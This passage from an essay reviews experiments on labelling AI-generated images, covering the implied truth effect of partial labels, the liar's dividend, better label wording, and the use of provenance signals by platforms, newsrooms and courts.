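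These accidents and politicians were fictional too, so the objection still applies. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar result from a study of political candidates. The deepfakes reduced support for the candidates even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks didn't undo all the damage.

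Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who are told the accusation is fake may keep using it because they have no other account of who was driving. If so, a correction should work better when it also includes what really happened, which would be useful for designing labels.

### Do unlabelled pictures seem more real?

If some generated pictures have labels, viewers may assume that the rest are photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by showing each participant in the two label groups six AI-generated pictures, only three of which were labelled. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label reduced belief in the labelled picture by about 0.091, while seeing labels on some pictures raised belief in the unlabelled ones by about 0.019. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect.

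These figures allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling does more good than harm. If q is the share of fake pictures with labels, then

average change in belief in fakes = −0.091q + 0.019(1 − q).

This is negative when q is above about 17%, meaning that people believe fakes less overall. In the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes, which would give a net benefit of about 0.017. The estimate assumes that the two effects stay the same however many pictures have labels. That may be wrong, since viewers who see labels everywhere could come to rely on them more.

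The extra belief in unlabelled pictures isn't always bad. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed real and generated pictures separately, belief in unlabelled real photographs of real events rose by 0.024, which is an improvement. Belief in unlabelled fakes rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

A real photograph with a false caption is more worrying, such as one of an old flood in another town presented as this morning's at Eastmere. It will never have an AI label, because AI didn't make it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed such posts more when other posts had labels, and they suggest also marking content known to be authentic. An earlier study of headlines, which Pawelczyk and colleagues discuss, supports this idea. When the researchers labelled some headlines "verified",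 people no longer gave extra trust to unlabelled ones.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can say the real footage is fake. The liar's dividend is what that person gains from the false claim, such as keeping voters' support after a scandal. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Spain's foreign minister, who in 2017 dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

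Five experiments with 15,287 American adults measured the effect in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive. In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was fake. One version of the claim emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

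After a written report, the two versions of the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose even among people from the opposing party. After a video, three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain. The fourth, from November 2022, showed a gain of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents.

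The results for video are reassuring, but they may be out of date. In 2022, people had far less experience of realistic generated video than they do now, and the share who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect. Politicians denied the written story but called the video a deepfake, and that claim may be harder to believe because somebody would have had to make the fake.

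It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on fakes. Claiming fakery gained the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising did, but its 0.06 advantage over a plain denial was not significant. People may have been simply responding to a denial, as they could have done long before AI. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now that people know about fakes, which their experiment can't test.

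Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that dismissing a real video may work better when the claim doesn't come from the accused. In their second experiment, a warning that a real confession was a deepfake reduced the share who judged Carter guilty from 89.7% to 65.8%. Participants seem to have thought the warning came from the social media platform. The drop for the influencer was much smaller, and the change in her average guilt rating wasn't statistically significant. A dishonest official might obtain such a warning by forging a watermark on real footage, or by quoting a chatbot that has mistaken the footage for a fake.

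Suspicion alone can harm an honest source. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, people who thought an article's picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. But some of them may have suspected the picture because they already disliked the outlet.

Political loyalty may affect people's judgments more than disclosure does. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a post about the war in Sudan that contained an AI-generated recording. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most commenters who rejected the post did so because it clashed with their political views. In 16.4% of comments, the writer accepted the recording but disputed the accompanying story. Comments are an imperfect guide to what silent readers thought, but these suggest many people weren't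 asking where the recording came from.

### When the label is true and the belief is false

Even if everyone who sees the picture of Eastmere General under water notices and believes the accurate "AI-generated" label, some may wrongly conclude that the hospital flooded and that the news site had no photograph of it. A label on a generated picture of a real flood could instead lead people to disbelieve that the flood happened, as labels did with true claims in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

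A better notice would say something about the event. If the film-maker has told the assistant that the flood is invented, the label could read "AI-generated scene of a flood that did not happen". Often the assistant won't know, but it can still write "AI-generated illustration, not evidence of a flood", which is true whether or not the flood happened. Such wording would also address the problem that Spearing and colleagues describe, at least when the assistant knows what happened. None of these experiments tested it on generated news pictures, so it might be too long for people to read.

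There is some evidence that people accept longer labels. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports that participants found more detailed labels on AI images clearer and more trustworthy, and engaged with the posts just as much. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites a study in which people responded better to a generated news image when the outlet said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used AI to save money.

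LeeYouk also describes a prototype social media feed that gives viewers much more information. The person posting a picture can attach the original, summarise the prompts and outline the parts that AI changed. Viewers can blur those parts and read the explanation on top of them, which is one way to display the map of guesses discussed earlier. Fifteen people tried posting with it, and another fifteen judged posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers reported becoming more aware of partial edits. Liking a post's disclosure didn't always make them trust its content, which is sensible, since a person can be completely open about having invented a scene.

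Such a system depends on people being willing to disclose their AI use. One creator in LeeYouk's preliminary study used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but didn't say so, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Honest creators would have less reason to hide small edits if labels distinguished an extended background from an invented flood.

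Most of this evidence comes from surveys in which people see a few posts and know they are taking part in a study. Platforms could measure how labels affect real sharing over months, and Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* calls on companies to publish more about the effects of their labels.

### Do journalists, platforms and courts benefit anyway?

Disclosure can be useful even if casual viewers ignore it, because other people and programs can act on it before or after a picture spreads. This is a good argument for hidden marks in particular.

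The evidence is clearest for platforms. Some already use signals in the files to label uploads, though unevenly. A platform can also use these signals to limit how widely it recommends a misleading post. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest combining labels with such measures, which don't depend on viewers noticing anything. However, if one platform strips the signal from a file, the next platform can't use it.

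For newsrooms, the benefit of disclosure depends on what else journalists check. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a case study of Adobe's system where Content Credentials are used alongside source checks and editorial review. Editors are less likely than casual viewers to assume a picture is true because it has no AI label, since they already check its source and date.

Courts need more caution because a mistake can send someone to prison. A signed record could help a prosecutor rebut a defendant's claim that real footage is a deepfake, or help a defendant expose a fake. But Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses in C2PA, so a court would still want testimony from whoever took the picture and an examination of the original file.

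None of the experiments in this section tested editors, moderators or judges, so they can't show how much better these groups decide when they have information about a picture's origin. The main reason to give them this information is that they can act on it. An editor who finds an AI watermark in the picture of Eastmere can phone the hospital before publishing and keep the picture out of the news.
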